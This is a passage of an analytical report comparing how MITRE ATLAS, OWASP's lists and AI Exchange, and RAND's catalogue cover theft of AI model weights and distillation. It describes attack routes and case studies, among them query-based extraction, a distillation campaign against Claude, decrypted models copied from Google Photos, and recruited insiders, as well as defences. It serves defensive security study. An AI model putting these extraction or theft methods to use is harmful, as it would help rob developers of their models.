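| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Realized | Valid Accounts | API keys, and the AI artifacts that an account can open |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Realized | None given | Nearly all of it, with six sub-techniques |
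| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Demonstrated | None given | All of it, but about data collection |
| Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) | Demonstrated | None given | All of it |
| AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Realized | None given | All of it, in two sentences |
| Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Demonstrated | None given | All of it |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Realized | The whole Exfiltration tactic | Almost none |

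#### Getting in

Valid Accounts mostly covers passwords and keys that the attacker has obtained from someone else. MITRE adds that a compromised account may give the attacker access to more AI artifacts, or permission to change them.

Nearly all the material on AI in phishing concerns AI as the attacker's tool, including chatbots that coax information out of people, cloned voices, and fake video calls. None of this is specific to model theft, since anyone in the finance department is as obvious a target for such a call as an engineer with access to the weights.

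AI Supply Chain Compromise is the most developed of the entries on infrastructure. Its sub-techniques are Hardware, AI Software, Data, Model, Container Registry and AI Agent Tool. They mainly describe how an attacker gets something harmful into the victim's systems, such as a model file with hidden code that runs when someone loads it. That code could then help steal a model, so the entry is relevant to theft even though it rarely mentions theft. Hardware is the least detailed sub-technique. Its description is two sentences long, it is rated only "feasible", and it doesn't mention using a tampered chip to read weights.

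#### Finding and taking the file

Once inside, the attacker can use the Discover AI Artifacts technique to locate the models. MITRE suggests that they may be in container registries (stores of packaged software), software repositories and model zoos. The description of the Collection tactic also mentions object stores, the bulk storage that cloud companies rent out, and the description of Lateral Movement mentions model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines. A defender could turn these passages into a decent checklist of places where copies of the weights might be.

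Attackers may be able to obtain some models without a break-in. Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) covers searches of public sources, including cloud storage, and lists file extensions to search for, such as .pth and .onnx. The entry is mainly about models that their owners meant to publish, but the same search would also find a model that someone had left exposed.

Full AI Model Access describes an attacker who has complete knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters, but not how the attacker got that knowledge. The only use MITRE mentions for a stolen copy is preparing attacks on the original. A rival company or government would probably just want to run the model.

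The technique Exfiltration via Cyber Means matches weight theft most closely, but its entry refers to ATT&CK for the methods. According to ATLAS's own description of the Exfiltration tactic, attackers may limit the size of each transmission, which would slow the theft of a file as large as a frontier model's weights.

#### What ATT&CK adds

All but two of ATLAS's 16 tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have a counterpart in ATT&CK. Of its 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 37 have an official link to an ATT&CK technique. Fifteen of those 37 date from late October 2025 or later, including entries for stealing passwords from a computer's memory and for breaking out of a container (a sealed-off environment for running software). ATLAS is slowly adding ordinary intrusion techniques, so the contrast between its two routes is less sharp than a year ago.

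ATT&CK is still far larger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the ATT&CK section on company networks had 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 703 detection strategies in October 2026. ATLAS has no equivalent section for detection strategies.

Sending readers to ATT&CK seems reasonable for a security team that already uses it, because a thief who copies a weights file uses many of the same methods as one who copies a customer database. But people who consult only ATLAS, such as machine learning engineers, would learn much more about how a customer could distil their model than about how an intruder could copy it. General advice about intrusion also can't cover what is unusual about weights, such as the size of the file or the number of places where copies accumulate.

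#### Insiders and buildings

No technique in ATLAS covers an employee whom someone has recruited, bribed or threatened. Nor does any cover an employee who decides to steal a model alone. The nearest entries all involve an outsider who deceives an employee or uses an employee's password. (One case study does have "as an Insider" in its title, but the insider is Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which researchers manipulated with an email.)

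An employee who copies the weights still has to find the file and get it out, and ATLAS can describe those later steps. It doesn't describe how the attacker gained a helper with a legitimate reason to open the file, and that legitimate access is what makes insiders hard to stop.

MITRE CTID publishes a separate Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base, which catalogues the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that insiders have used on company networks. It includes "observable human indicators", which are attributes of the people involved. CTID's research in 2026 is about how to tell when an insider is using an innocent-looking action, such as zipping files, for a malicious purpose. The same difficulty arises when an engineer copies a model, but none of ATLAS's techniques refers readers to the knowledge base.

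ATLAS also has no technique for physical theft, such as breaking into a data centre or stealing a disk. Its Physical Environment Access technique instead concerns the places where an AI system collects its data, where an attacker might change what a camera records.

### The case studies

MITRE classes 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises and the other 18 as incidents. Not all the incidents were malicious. One was a researcher's discovery that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account.

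Going by their summaries, six case studies clearly involve taking a model or gaining the ability to take one.

| Route | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | ProofPoint Evasion (2019); Attack on Machine Translation Services (2020) | Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude (2026) |
| Model files | Organization Confusion on Hugging Face (2023); AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack (2023); Google Photos AI Model Extraction (2025) | None |

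In the ProofPoint case, researchers built a copy of a company's spam filter and used it to work out how to get malicious emails past the real one. In the Hugging Face case, a researcher set up fake accounts for real organisations on a model-sharing site. Employees asked to join, and the researcher had full access to any models they uploaded. The supply chain case is more an exposure than a theft. Trend Micro, a security company, found over 8,000 misconfigured container registries on the internet. They held more than 1,000 different AI models, which anyone could download without a password.

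The Claude campaigns are the only real attacks in the table. MITRE records that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities such as writing code and using tools. Each account averaged fewer than 700 queries. The record is based on Anthropic's own report, so it gives the victim's account.

#### Attack on Machine Translation Services

In 2020, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley sent text to Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate, which all had public websites and APIs. The group collected the translations and used them to train a model whose quality came close to that of the best commercial systems.

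The researchers then used the copy to attack the original services. With full access to their own model, they could work out which changes to a sentence would make the model fail, which they could not do on a service they could only query. MITRE calls this method "black-box transfer", and it works when the copy is close enough to the target that the same inputs cause errors in both. Here, the inputs caused wrong words, vulgar output and missing sentences on the Google and Systran websites.

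This exercise fits both of ATLAS's entries for distillation, because the researchers showed that someone could copy a commercial model's function, and they used the copy to stage a further attack.

#### Google Photos AI Model Extraction

In 2025, the security company Skyld took apart the Google Photos app for Android, which includes small models for editing and analysing pictures. Some of the model files were unencrypted in the app's assets, some were inside its compiled code, and others were encrypted on the phone's storage.

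Skyld's researchers first located the models by examining the app's files. For the encrypted ones, they used Frida, a tool for inspecting and changing a program while it runs. The app has to decrypt a model before using it, so the researchers waited until it had done so and copied the decrypted version, which gave them the original models rather than imitations.

Encryption could not have protected the model much better, because the researchers controlled the phone that decrypted it. A company that runs a frontier model on its own servers is better protected, since an attacker would first have to get control of those servers. But a similar risk applies to any model that a developer installs on a customer's equipment.

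#### Cases that are close to theft

ATLAS also has a case study of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 because of worries about misuse. Researchers at Brown University rebuilt it from OpenAI's published description and openly available materials. They did not query the model or take its weights, so this wasn't theft by either method, but OpenAI still lost control over who had such a model.

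In two other incidents, attackers used stolen credentials to run models that victims were paying for. Researchers estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for a single Claude model. In both, the attackers stole a service, and neither summary suggests that anyone copied a model.

Two cases are harder to classify. In an exercise, Microsoft's red team exfiltrated data from one of the company's cloud services, and that data may have included a model. In the ShadowRay incident, attackers spent at least seven months exploiting exposed clusters of computers that ran AI workloads. MITRE reports that such attackers can steal valuable information, but does not specify models. If the ShadowRay attackers did copy models, the incident would be the first real theft of model files in ATLAS.

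### The mitigations

Several of ATLAS's 37 mitigations are relevant to theft. The table matches them to the theft entries based on their descriptions, so the matches may differ in places from MITRE's own links.

| Theft entry | Mitigations that fit |
|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production |
| Extract AI Model | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate; AI Telemetry Logging; Predictive AI Output Obfuscation |
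| Phishing | User Training |
| Valid Accounts | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest; Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Code Signing; Verify AI Artifacts; Vulnerability Scanning; AI Bill of Materials |
| AI Artifact Collection and Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest; Encrypt Sensitive Information |
| Full AI Model Access | AI Model Distribution Methods; Limit Model Artifact Release |

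AI Intellectual Property Theft is the result of the other entries, so any of these could help to prevent it.

MITRE's most careful advice is on limiting queries. It recommends both short-term limits on each user, key or device and longer-term quotas, and warns defenders to watch for attackers who rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. It also says limits may not help against an attack that needs few queries.

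MITRE restricts output obfuscation (rounding scores or leaving them out) to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score things. This is odd, because withholding scores also makes it much more expensive to extract the last layer of a language model. The mitigations also don't include hiding a model's reasoning from customers. The ones that apply to distilling a chatbot are query limits, identity checks and logging, which can slow the attacker down or help catch them afterwards.

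Among the mitigations against theft of model files, AI Model Distribution Methods applies directly to the Google Photos case. MITRE advises developers to consider serving models from the cloud instead of putting them on customers' devices. Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest calls for access controls on model registries and fewer staff with access to production models. It is the closest thing in ATLAS to a defence against insiders, although the description doesn't mention them. The entry for Encrypt Sensitive Information is a single sentence with a link to ATT&CK, and it doesn't address weights that a server has decrypted to run.

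No mitigation in ATLAS limits how much data can leave the network where the weights are stored. Such a limit is one of the more promising defences against a thief who is already inside the network, because weight files are large.

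## How the OWASP top-ten lists treat model theft

OWASP's top-ten lists have shifted their focus from theft of the weights file towards theft through the API. In 2023, the machine-learning list defined model theft as access to a model's parameters, and the first LLM list covered break-ins and disloyal employees as well as queries. The 2025 LLM list has no separate entry for theft and mostly describes theft through queries. The 2026 edition seems to continue in that direction. OWASP's much longer *AI Exchange* still treats each route to theft separately.

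### The machine-learning list

Model Theft is the fifth entry in OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10. According to *ML05:2023 モデル盗用 (Model Theft)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, the attack occurs when an attacker gains access to the model's parameters. This definition covers weight theft and arguably parameter extraction, but not distillation, which doesn't give the attacker access to the model's parameters.

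OWASP recommends seven defences: encryption, access control (such as two-factor authentication), regular backups, code obfuscation, watermarks, legal protection through patents or trade secrets, and monitoring of how people use the model. Backups are a strange choice because they help recover lost files, whereas a thief normally copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Each backup is also one more copy to guard.

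None of the seven measures limits how often a customer can query the model or how much detail it returns. This gap matters more in a list for all machine learning than it would in one for chatbots, because the general list also covers simple models, which are the easiest to copy through queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy a regression model for yes-or-no classification, and encrypting the model's file would not have stopped them.

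In OWASP's example, an attacker working for a competitor reverse engineers a company's model, either by disassembling its binary code or by obtaining the training data and algorithm. Skyld's researchers used roughly the first method on Google Photos. The second doesn't fit OWASP's definition very well, since someone with the data and algorithm could train a new model without seeing the original's parameters.

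The entry rates exploitability at 4, detectability at 3 and technical impact at 4, and labels all three "moderate". OWASP offers these scores only as a sample assessment of the example, so readers can't use them to compare the theft of a spam filter with the theft of a frontier model.

The list appears to be dormant. OWASP classes the project as an "Incubator", its label for experimental work, and *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an independent reference page, calls the list a dormant draft at version 0.3. The entry is therefore better evidence of how OWASP's volunteers saw model theft in 2023 than of what they would recommend now.

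### Model Theft in the first LLM list

The first edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications listed Model Theft last, as LLM10. Its definition was much broader than the one in the machine-learning list, covering the copying or physical theft of a proprietary model and the extraction of weights and parameters to create a functional equivalent.

OWASP illustrated the entry with five attack scenarios, three of which did not involve querying the model. The table shows what happened to each in the next edition.

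| Scenario in the first edition | Kind of attack | Treatment in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits a flaw in a company's infrastructure and copies models from its repository | Intrusion | No scenario, though access controls on repositories remain among the defences |
| A disgruntled employee leaks the model or related files | Insider | No scenario, only a passing mention of "insider risks" |
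| An attacker collects answers from the API and builds a shadow model | Queries | Kept, as Model Extraction via API |
| A security failure in the supply chain leaks information about the model | Supplier | No equivalent in the entry that absorbed Model Theft |
| An attacker gets past the model's input filters and uses a side channel to retrieve information about it | Side channel | Kept almost unchanged |

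The first edition, from 2023, also described functional model replication, in which an attacker uses the target to generate training data for another model. It was one of the entry's general examples of the vulnerability, and the 2025 edition made it a full scenario.

OWASP's original defences were similarly mixed. They included strict access controls on repositories and training environments, audits of access logs, rate limits, watermarks and, briefly, tighter physical security. The short entry made clear that a model could be stolen without querying it, but gave no detail on how to recognise a disloyal employee or keep an intruder away from the weights.

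### What the 2025 edition kept

The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, merged two of the original entries. Model Denial of Service absorbed Model Theft and became Unbounded Consumption, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for testing AI agents.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups attacks that exploit the same weakness, an application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Inference is the process by which a model produces an answer. Someone with unlimited use of a model can overload it, run up the owner's bill or collect enough answers to copy it. This is a sensible way to group query-based attacks, because limiting use helps against all of them.

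Weight theft doesn't fit a category defined by inferences, because an intruder who copies a file from a storage server runs none. The scenarios about repositories and employees therefore had no natural place in it, and OWASP didn't move them to another entry. The 2025 list has a Supply Chain entry, but OWASP's summary of it is about damage to the integrity of data, models and deployment platforms, so it covers harmful changes to a system rather than theft from it.

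The merger could have been a deliberate narrowing or just a side effect of tidying the list. The entry's contributors had apparently not forgotten stolen weights, since they cite RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* and an article on how Meta's LLaMA leaked, alongside Carlini and colleagues' extraction paper.

#### The three kinds of theft that remain

Seven examples of vulnerability appear in the 2025 entry. Four concern overload or cost, and the other three concern theft.

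In **Model Extraction via API**, an attacker sends carefully crafted inputs and collects enough outputs to "replicate a partial model or create a shadow model". The wording covers both parameter extraction and distillation.

**Functional Model Replication** is distillation with synthetic training data. OWASP says it avoids the limits of traditional query-based extraction, although the attacker still has to query the target to generate the data. The two examples overlap so much that a defender could treat them as one.

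The 2025 entry explicitly mentions harvesting a model's weights only under **Side-Channel Attacks**. In security, a side channel usually means an unintended physical or behavioural clue, such as how long a chip takes or how much power it draws. OWASP instead describes an attacker who exploits or bypasses the model's input filters and sends information about the model to a remote machine, which sounds more like using a compromised application to smuggle data out. One of the references, *I Know What You See*, describes a real side-channel attack based on power consumption, but it recovers the images fed into a neural network, not the weights.

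The distinction affects the choice of defence. OWASP recommends sandboxing, which restricts the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs. If a manipulated application could reach a file, a sandbox could stop it from sending that file to an attacker. It would not stop someone from measuring a chip's power consumption.

#### Fifteen defences

The entry lists 15 defences, which are broader in scope than the attacks. The table groups them by main purpose, though some serve more than one. Rate limits, for example, also protect against overload.

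| Main purpose | Defences in the 2025 entry |
|---|---|
| Making it harder to copy a model through queries | Restricting logit bias and log-probabilities; rate limits; logging and anomaly detection; watermarks; training the model to detect extraction attempts |
| Preventing overload and runaway costs | Input size limits; resource management; timeouts and throttling; graceful degradation; limits on queued actions |
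| Protecting stored models | Access controls; a central inventory of models; automated deployment with approval steps |
| Containing a manipulated model | Sandboxing |
| Handling erratic output | Filtering "glitch tokens", which can make a model misbehave |

The three defences for stored models are left over from the first edition. They are reasonable advice, but none of the 2025 examples shows why a company would need them. A developer who works from the attacks to the defences could easily give them the lowest priority, or assume they are general good practice.

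OWASP's advice on queries is better than MITRE's in one respect. ATLAS recommends hiding or rounding scores only for predictive models, while OWASP tells developers of language models to restrict log-probabilities and logit bias, the two features that Carlini and colleagues combined to extract the last layer of OpenAI's models.

OWASP's advice on rate limits is less thorough than MITRE's. It recommends a cap on requests from "a single source entity" but doesn't warn, as MITRE does, about attackers who rotate accounts. The campaigns against Claude averaged fewer than 700 queries per account, so a cap on each account might have missed most of them.

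### The edition of August 2026

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a change in the entry's focus from denial of service to "cost asymmetry", meaning that an attacker can set off very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Agents that call other tools make this asymmetry worse, as do reasoning models, which can do a great deal of work in response to one short question. Concern about model theft doesn't seem to be the reason for the rise.

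To address that problem, OWASP now calls for spending caps, cost controls that count tokens as well as requests, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its usage becomes excessive.

Cost asymmetry describes distillation poorly, however. A distiller with a paid account pays for every answer, and the provider may profit from the traffic. The distiller pays far less for answers than the developer paid to train the model, but a spending cap addresses that difference only by limiting how many answers one customer can buy. The cap would help more against a distiller who uses stolen credentials, because the victim's bill would reach the cap.

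The entry still covers theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the theft of intellectual property "through model cloning" among the entry's consequences, and Respan also mentions model theft through cloning. Both describe copying a model's behaviour, and neither they nor Invicti's account of the changes mentions stolen weights. These are summaries, so the full text may still mention weights, but they make it unlikely that OWASP brought back the intrusion and insider scenarios of 2023.

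Two other parts of the edition are relevant to theft:

- **Sensitive Information Disclosure**, in second place, now treats log-probabilities, response times and similar signals as channels through which an application can leak data, according to Respan. An attacker could use the same signals to infer a model's dimensions. The entry is about confidential, regulated or proprietary data in general, so a developer would have to make the connection to model theft alone.
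- **A new appendix** maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including both ATLAS and ATT&CK, as Invicti reports. A reader who follows the mappings could reach MITRE's material on intrusion, though only by leaving OWASP's list.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that OWASP still recommends sandboxing, partly to restrict an attacker's ability to send data to an external destination. This comes close to the limit on outgoing data that ATLAS lacks. But the sandbox restricts what the language model can reach, so it would not restrict a thief who logs in to the storage server with an engineer's password.

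The older editions are still in use. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the new one appeared. Simpson's *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) still advertised model theft as one of the list's topics in October, nearly two years after OWASP removed the entry of that name. "OWASP's LLM10" could therefore mean Model Theft, Unbounded Consumption or, since August, Improper Output Handling.

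### How OWASP combines votes and incidents

OWASP based earlier editions on a vote by practitioners, and for 2026 it added a check against recorded incidents. OWASP (2026) describes these in its announcement only as "thousands of real-world incidents", but Invicti and Respan both report that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public sources, mainly vulnerability databases, and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them (86%). The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

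A simplified example shows what these weights can do. Suppose that each category receives a score from 0 to 10 for votes (v) and another for incidents (d), and that the combined score is

0.75v + 0.25d

The scores below are invented, and OWASP's own method of turning votes and counts into ranks may differ.

| Category | Votes | Incidents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely feared, seldom recorded | 10 | 1 | 7.75 |
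| Moderately feared, often recorded | 6 | 10 | 7.00 |
| Less feared, sometimes recorded | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Somewhat feared, never recorded | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |

The top category stays first despite its low incident score. Much the same happened to prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first although it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. In the bottom two rows, by contrast, incidents decide the order. The harm with no recorded incidents ranks below the other, although it scored slightly higher on votes.

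OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the engineer Advait Patel as saying that votes show what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. Patel considers the gap between them the interesting part. Misinformation has the widest gap, with few votes and many incidents, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

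Model theft no longer has its own category, so its rank can't be compared across editions. People who voted for Unbounded Consumption may have been thinking of overloaded servers, unexpected bills or copied models, and the published rank combines all of these. The category's move to sixth place therefore doesn't show whether concern about theft rose or fell.

The chosen databases probably also underrepresent theft. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, usually so that someone can fix them. Model theft can involve such a flaw. For example, the ProofPoint attack in ATLAS has an official vulnerability number, CVE-2019-20634, because the company's email product exposed the scores that the researchers needed to copy its filter. But a distillation campaign through ordinary accounts often involves no comparable flaw, and neither does an employee's copying of a file that they have permission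 to open. A company may also fail to discover a theft of weights, or prefer to keep quiet about it.

### What a rank can show about a rare, severe harm

A high place in the top ten is fairly good evidence that practitioners see a problem often or worry about it a lot, which is useful to a team that is building an ordinary application and has time to fix only a few things. A low place, or none, is much weaker evidence of how bad a harm would be.

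Frequency and severity can easily point in different directions. Imagine a developer with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing weights worth $1 billion, and a hundred minor outages a year that cost $20,000 each. The expected loss from theft is $10 million a year and the expected loss from outages is $2 million. In most years, though, the record would contain a hundred outages and no thefts. (These figures are invented too.)

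Voters can correct for this if they consider severity, and because votes count heavily, the final ranking would then reflect their judgement. But OWASP's voters could not rank weight theft higher without also raising denial of service. They also had only ten places to fill and were judging risks to applications built on language models. Many of these applications use another company's model, so even a voter who considered weight theft catastrophic might reasonably have left it out.

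An empty incident record could mean that few people try to steal weights, that defences work, or that thefts go undetected. OWASP could argue that defences affect prompt injection because many teams report working on it and researchers keep demonstrating attacks. The public record on weight theft is much thinner, so a similar argument would be mostly guesswork.

The list's subject matter is also a factor. CrowdStrike says OWASP's original top ten, for web applications, covers weaknesses in authentication and access control, while the LLM list concentrates on model behaviour, training influence, exposed context and the actions a model takes. On that division, an unprotected weights file is closer to Broken Access Control, the first entry on the web list, than to anything on the LLM list. But that entry applies to all kinds of software, so it gives an AI developer no particular reason to think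 of the weights.

### The AI Exchange's three entries

OWASP's *AI Exchange* does not rank threats. It uses its three entries for model theft (from a live system, from the engineering environment and through use of the model) to illustrate how it sorts threats by location rather than impact.

Grouping attacks by location makes weight theft harder to overlook than grouping them by weakness. A company might restrict its API very well and still leave a copy of the weights in a repository that every contractor can read. It could then mark nearly all the attacks under Unbounded Consumption as addressed. The *AI Exchange* covers the API, the repository and the server that runs the model in separate parts of the guide.

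The 2025 top ten lost the middle category most completely. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* treats the engineering environment and the supply chain as attack surfaces, and explains that data science brings new elements into that environment that need protection. Engineers collect and prepare large amounts of data there, and train the model there too. Ordinary software development has no close equivalent to a directory of half-trained models, each of which may be nearly as valuable as the finished one.

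Most of the defences in OWASP's top-ten lists fit one of the three places:

| Where the theft happens | Defences from the top-ten lists that fit |
|---|---|
| Running system | Encryption, access control, sandboxing |
| Engineering environment | Access controls on repositories and training environments, a model inventory, approval steps for deployment |
| Through use | Rate limits, restricted log-probabilities, anomaly detection, watermarks |

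OWASP's *AI Exchange* also has a way to deal with rare, severe harms. It sets out a risk analysis in which each organisation identifies the threats that apply to it, estimates the likelihood and impact of each, and decides how to respond, so priorities can differ between organisations. A developer of frontier models could therefore rate weight theft as unlikely and still put it first because of its impact. The *AI Exchange* provides separate overviews for organisations that train or fine-tune a generative model and for those that use one as is, and includes a step for checking which responsibilities fall to someone else.

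This depends on the organisation's estimates, and few companies have much evidence of how likely model theft is, since victims may hide it or never notice it. It also takes far more work than reading a top-ten list.

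## How RAND's catalogue of weight theft is built

Few companies have the evidence to estimate their own risk of model theft, so RAND asked experts. Its researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and had the experts judge how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed at each. They used those judgements to decide which protections a developer needs against each kind of attacker. Two of the vectors, model extraction and model distillation, copy a model through its answers. The other 36 are ways of reaching the weights file or getting past whatever protects it.

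### Scope and sources

RAND limited the catalogue to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of a frontier model's weights. The word "mimicry" covers distillation. The catalogue leaves out poisoned training data, and prompt injection that doesn't run code, because a weight thief is less likely to use them. It also leaves out models that their developers have published, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

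The estimates come mainly from interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Another four had worked for such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats.

The researchers collected possible vectors from the interviews and from published work, and admitted each one on any of three grounds:

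- They found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely. RAND used this ground for several of the AI-specific vectors.
- Several experts testified that it had happened, although there was no public evidence. This ground let in a few advanced methods that some states use.

RAND counted attacks on any digital system as real-world evidence, and most of its hundreds of examples involve banks, shops, government agencies and ordinary software companies. These examples are good evidence that a method works against organisations with something to protect, but much weaker evidence that anyone has used it to steal a model.

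### From attackers to security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
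| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover | SL4 |
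| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure that took decades to build | SL5 |

RAND scores each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The score applies to a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. It also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

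An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 4 doesn't mean the attacker would probably get them. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, would succeed about one time in three.

The researchers showed draft scores to the experts, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate each other. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers discarded any claim contradicted by known attacks. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average.

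A protection against a vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. The table applies this rule to one vector that works through people and one that works through queries.

| Step | Bribes and cooperation | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it works | Espionage cases, including two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 and accused of selling information to China | Researchers' extraction of the last layer of OpenAI models |
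| Scores, OC1 to OC5 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Lowest class above 1 | OC3 | OC4 |
| Level where protection should start | SL3 | SL4 |
| A measure RAND lists there | An insider threat programme | Small random changes to the model's outputs |

RAND treated the rule as a starting point and adjusted the levels after further rounds of consultation. For example, a limit on queries from each account appears at SL3, although extraction alone would not require it until SL4. The limit also slows distillation, which already scores 2 for OC3.

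Applying the rule to all 38 vectors shows where the burden falls.

| Lowest class that scores above 1 | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | Social engineering, such as phishing |
| OC2 | 5 | Finding and exploiting a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about |
| OC3 | 14 | Extortion |
| OC4 | 8 | Candidate placement |
| OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

(RAND's text counts eight vectors as likely infeasible for everyone below OC4. By its own scores there are nine, including military takeover.)

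The cut-off can understate the risk of theft. A score of 1 can mean a chance of success as high as 20%, yet RAND treats such an attack as likely infeasible for that class. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the cut-off doesn't account for this. The omission matters most for attacks that are cheap and safe to repeat, such as querying a model, and less for an armed break-in, where one failure probably ends the campaign.

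RAND's scores assume a victim with SL1 protection, so a frontier developer with better protection should be harder to rob than the scores suggest. RAND nevertheless thought its assessments were more likely to understate the danger, partly because many of its national security experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

### The nine categories

The categories are for readability, and some overlap. A phishing email that installs malware, for example, could belong to more than one.

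| Category | Vectors | A case that RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw that had had a fix for over two years |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by targeted phishing |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud |
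| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with the wrong permissions |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | A user of MathGPT, which turned questions into Python code, got it to run code of the user's choosing |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers worked out passwords from the sound of typing, using a phone's microphone |
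| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners put keyloggers on a London bank's computers |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Intruders reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Cuba had a spy inside American intelligence for well over a decade |

The first four categories contain 15 vectors and cover ordinary computer security. The experts largely agreed about them. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, spying and human intelligence. Academics study these less, and fewer attackers use them. The experts also agreed less about what states can do than about what weak attackers can do, so the scores are least reliable for states, the attackers that most worry governments.

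Physical access is the largest category, although most of its vectors are hard. Armed break-in, defeating the security built into hardware, and disabling locks and cameras all score 1 for attackers up to OC3. Leaving a USB stick in the car park for an employee to plug in, however, needs hardly any skill and scores 2 even for amateurs.

A theft would normally combine several categories of attack. For instance, many experts do not believe that anyone could take the full weights through a side channel, because side channels leak data too slowly. But a decryption key is tiny, and an attacker who reads one from a chip's electrical emissions could use it to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained by other means.

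RAND concludes that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer might have excellent software security and still lose the weights because a researcher left a copy on an old server.

### Employees, spies and mistakes

The human intelligence category covers deliberate attempts to use people. Its five vectors range from approaching one employee to making an arrangement with the company's leaders.

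| Vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Someone pays or persuades an employee to help, or finds one who already wants to |
| Extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Someone threatens an employee or the employee's family |
| Candidate placement | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | A state trains an agent who then applies for a sensitive job |
| Organisational leverage attacks | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | An investor presses the company into a partnership that gives the partner access |
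| Organisationally approved access | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Some or all of the company's leaders knowingly provide access, perhaps for payment |

Recruiting an employee may be easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might refuse to help a foreign intelligence service but agree to help a supposed campaign group. The recruiter can also create grounds for blackmail. In RAND's example, the recruiter gets the employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then explains how serious that was and threatens to report them.

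Insider risk extends well beyond these five vectors. An employee who means no harm can appear under credentials for falling for a phishing email, under bypassed security for misconfiguring a database, or under physical access for having a laptop stolen in a hotel. A disgruntled employee who plans a theft alone belongs to attacker class OC3, along with crime syndicates. RAND covers insiders much more fully than ATLAS, which has no technique for an employee who chooses to steal a model.

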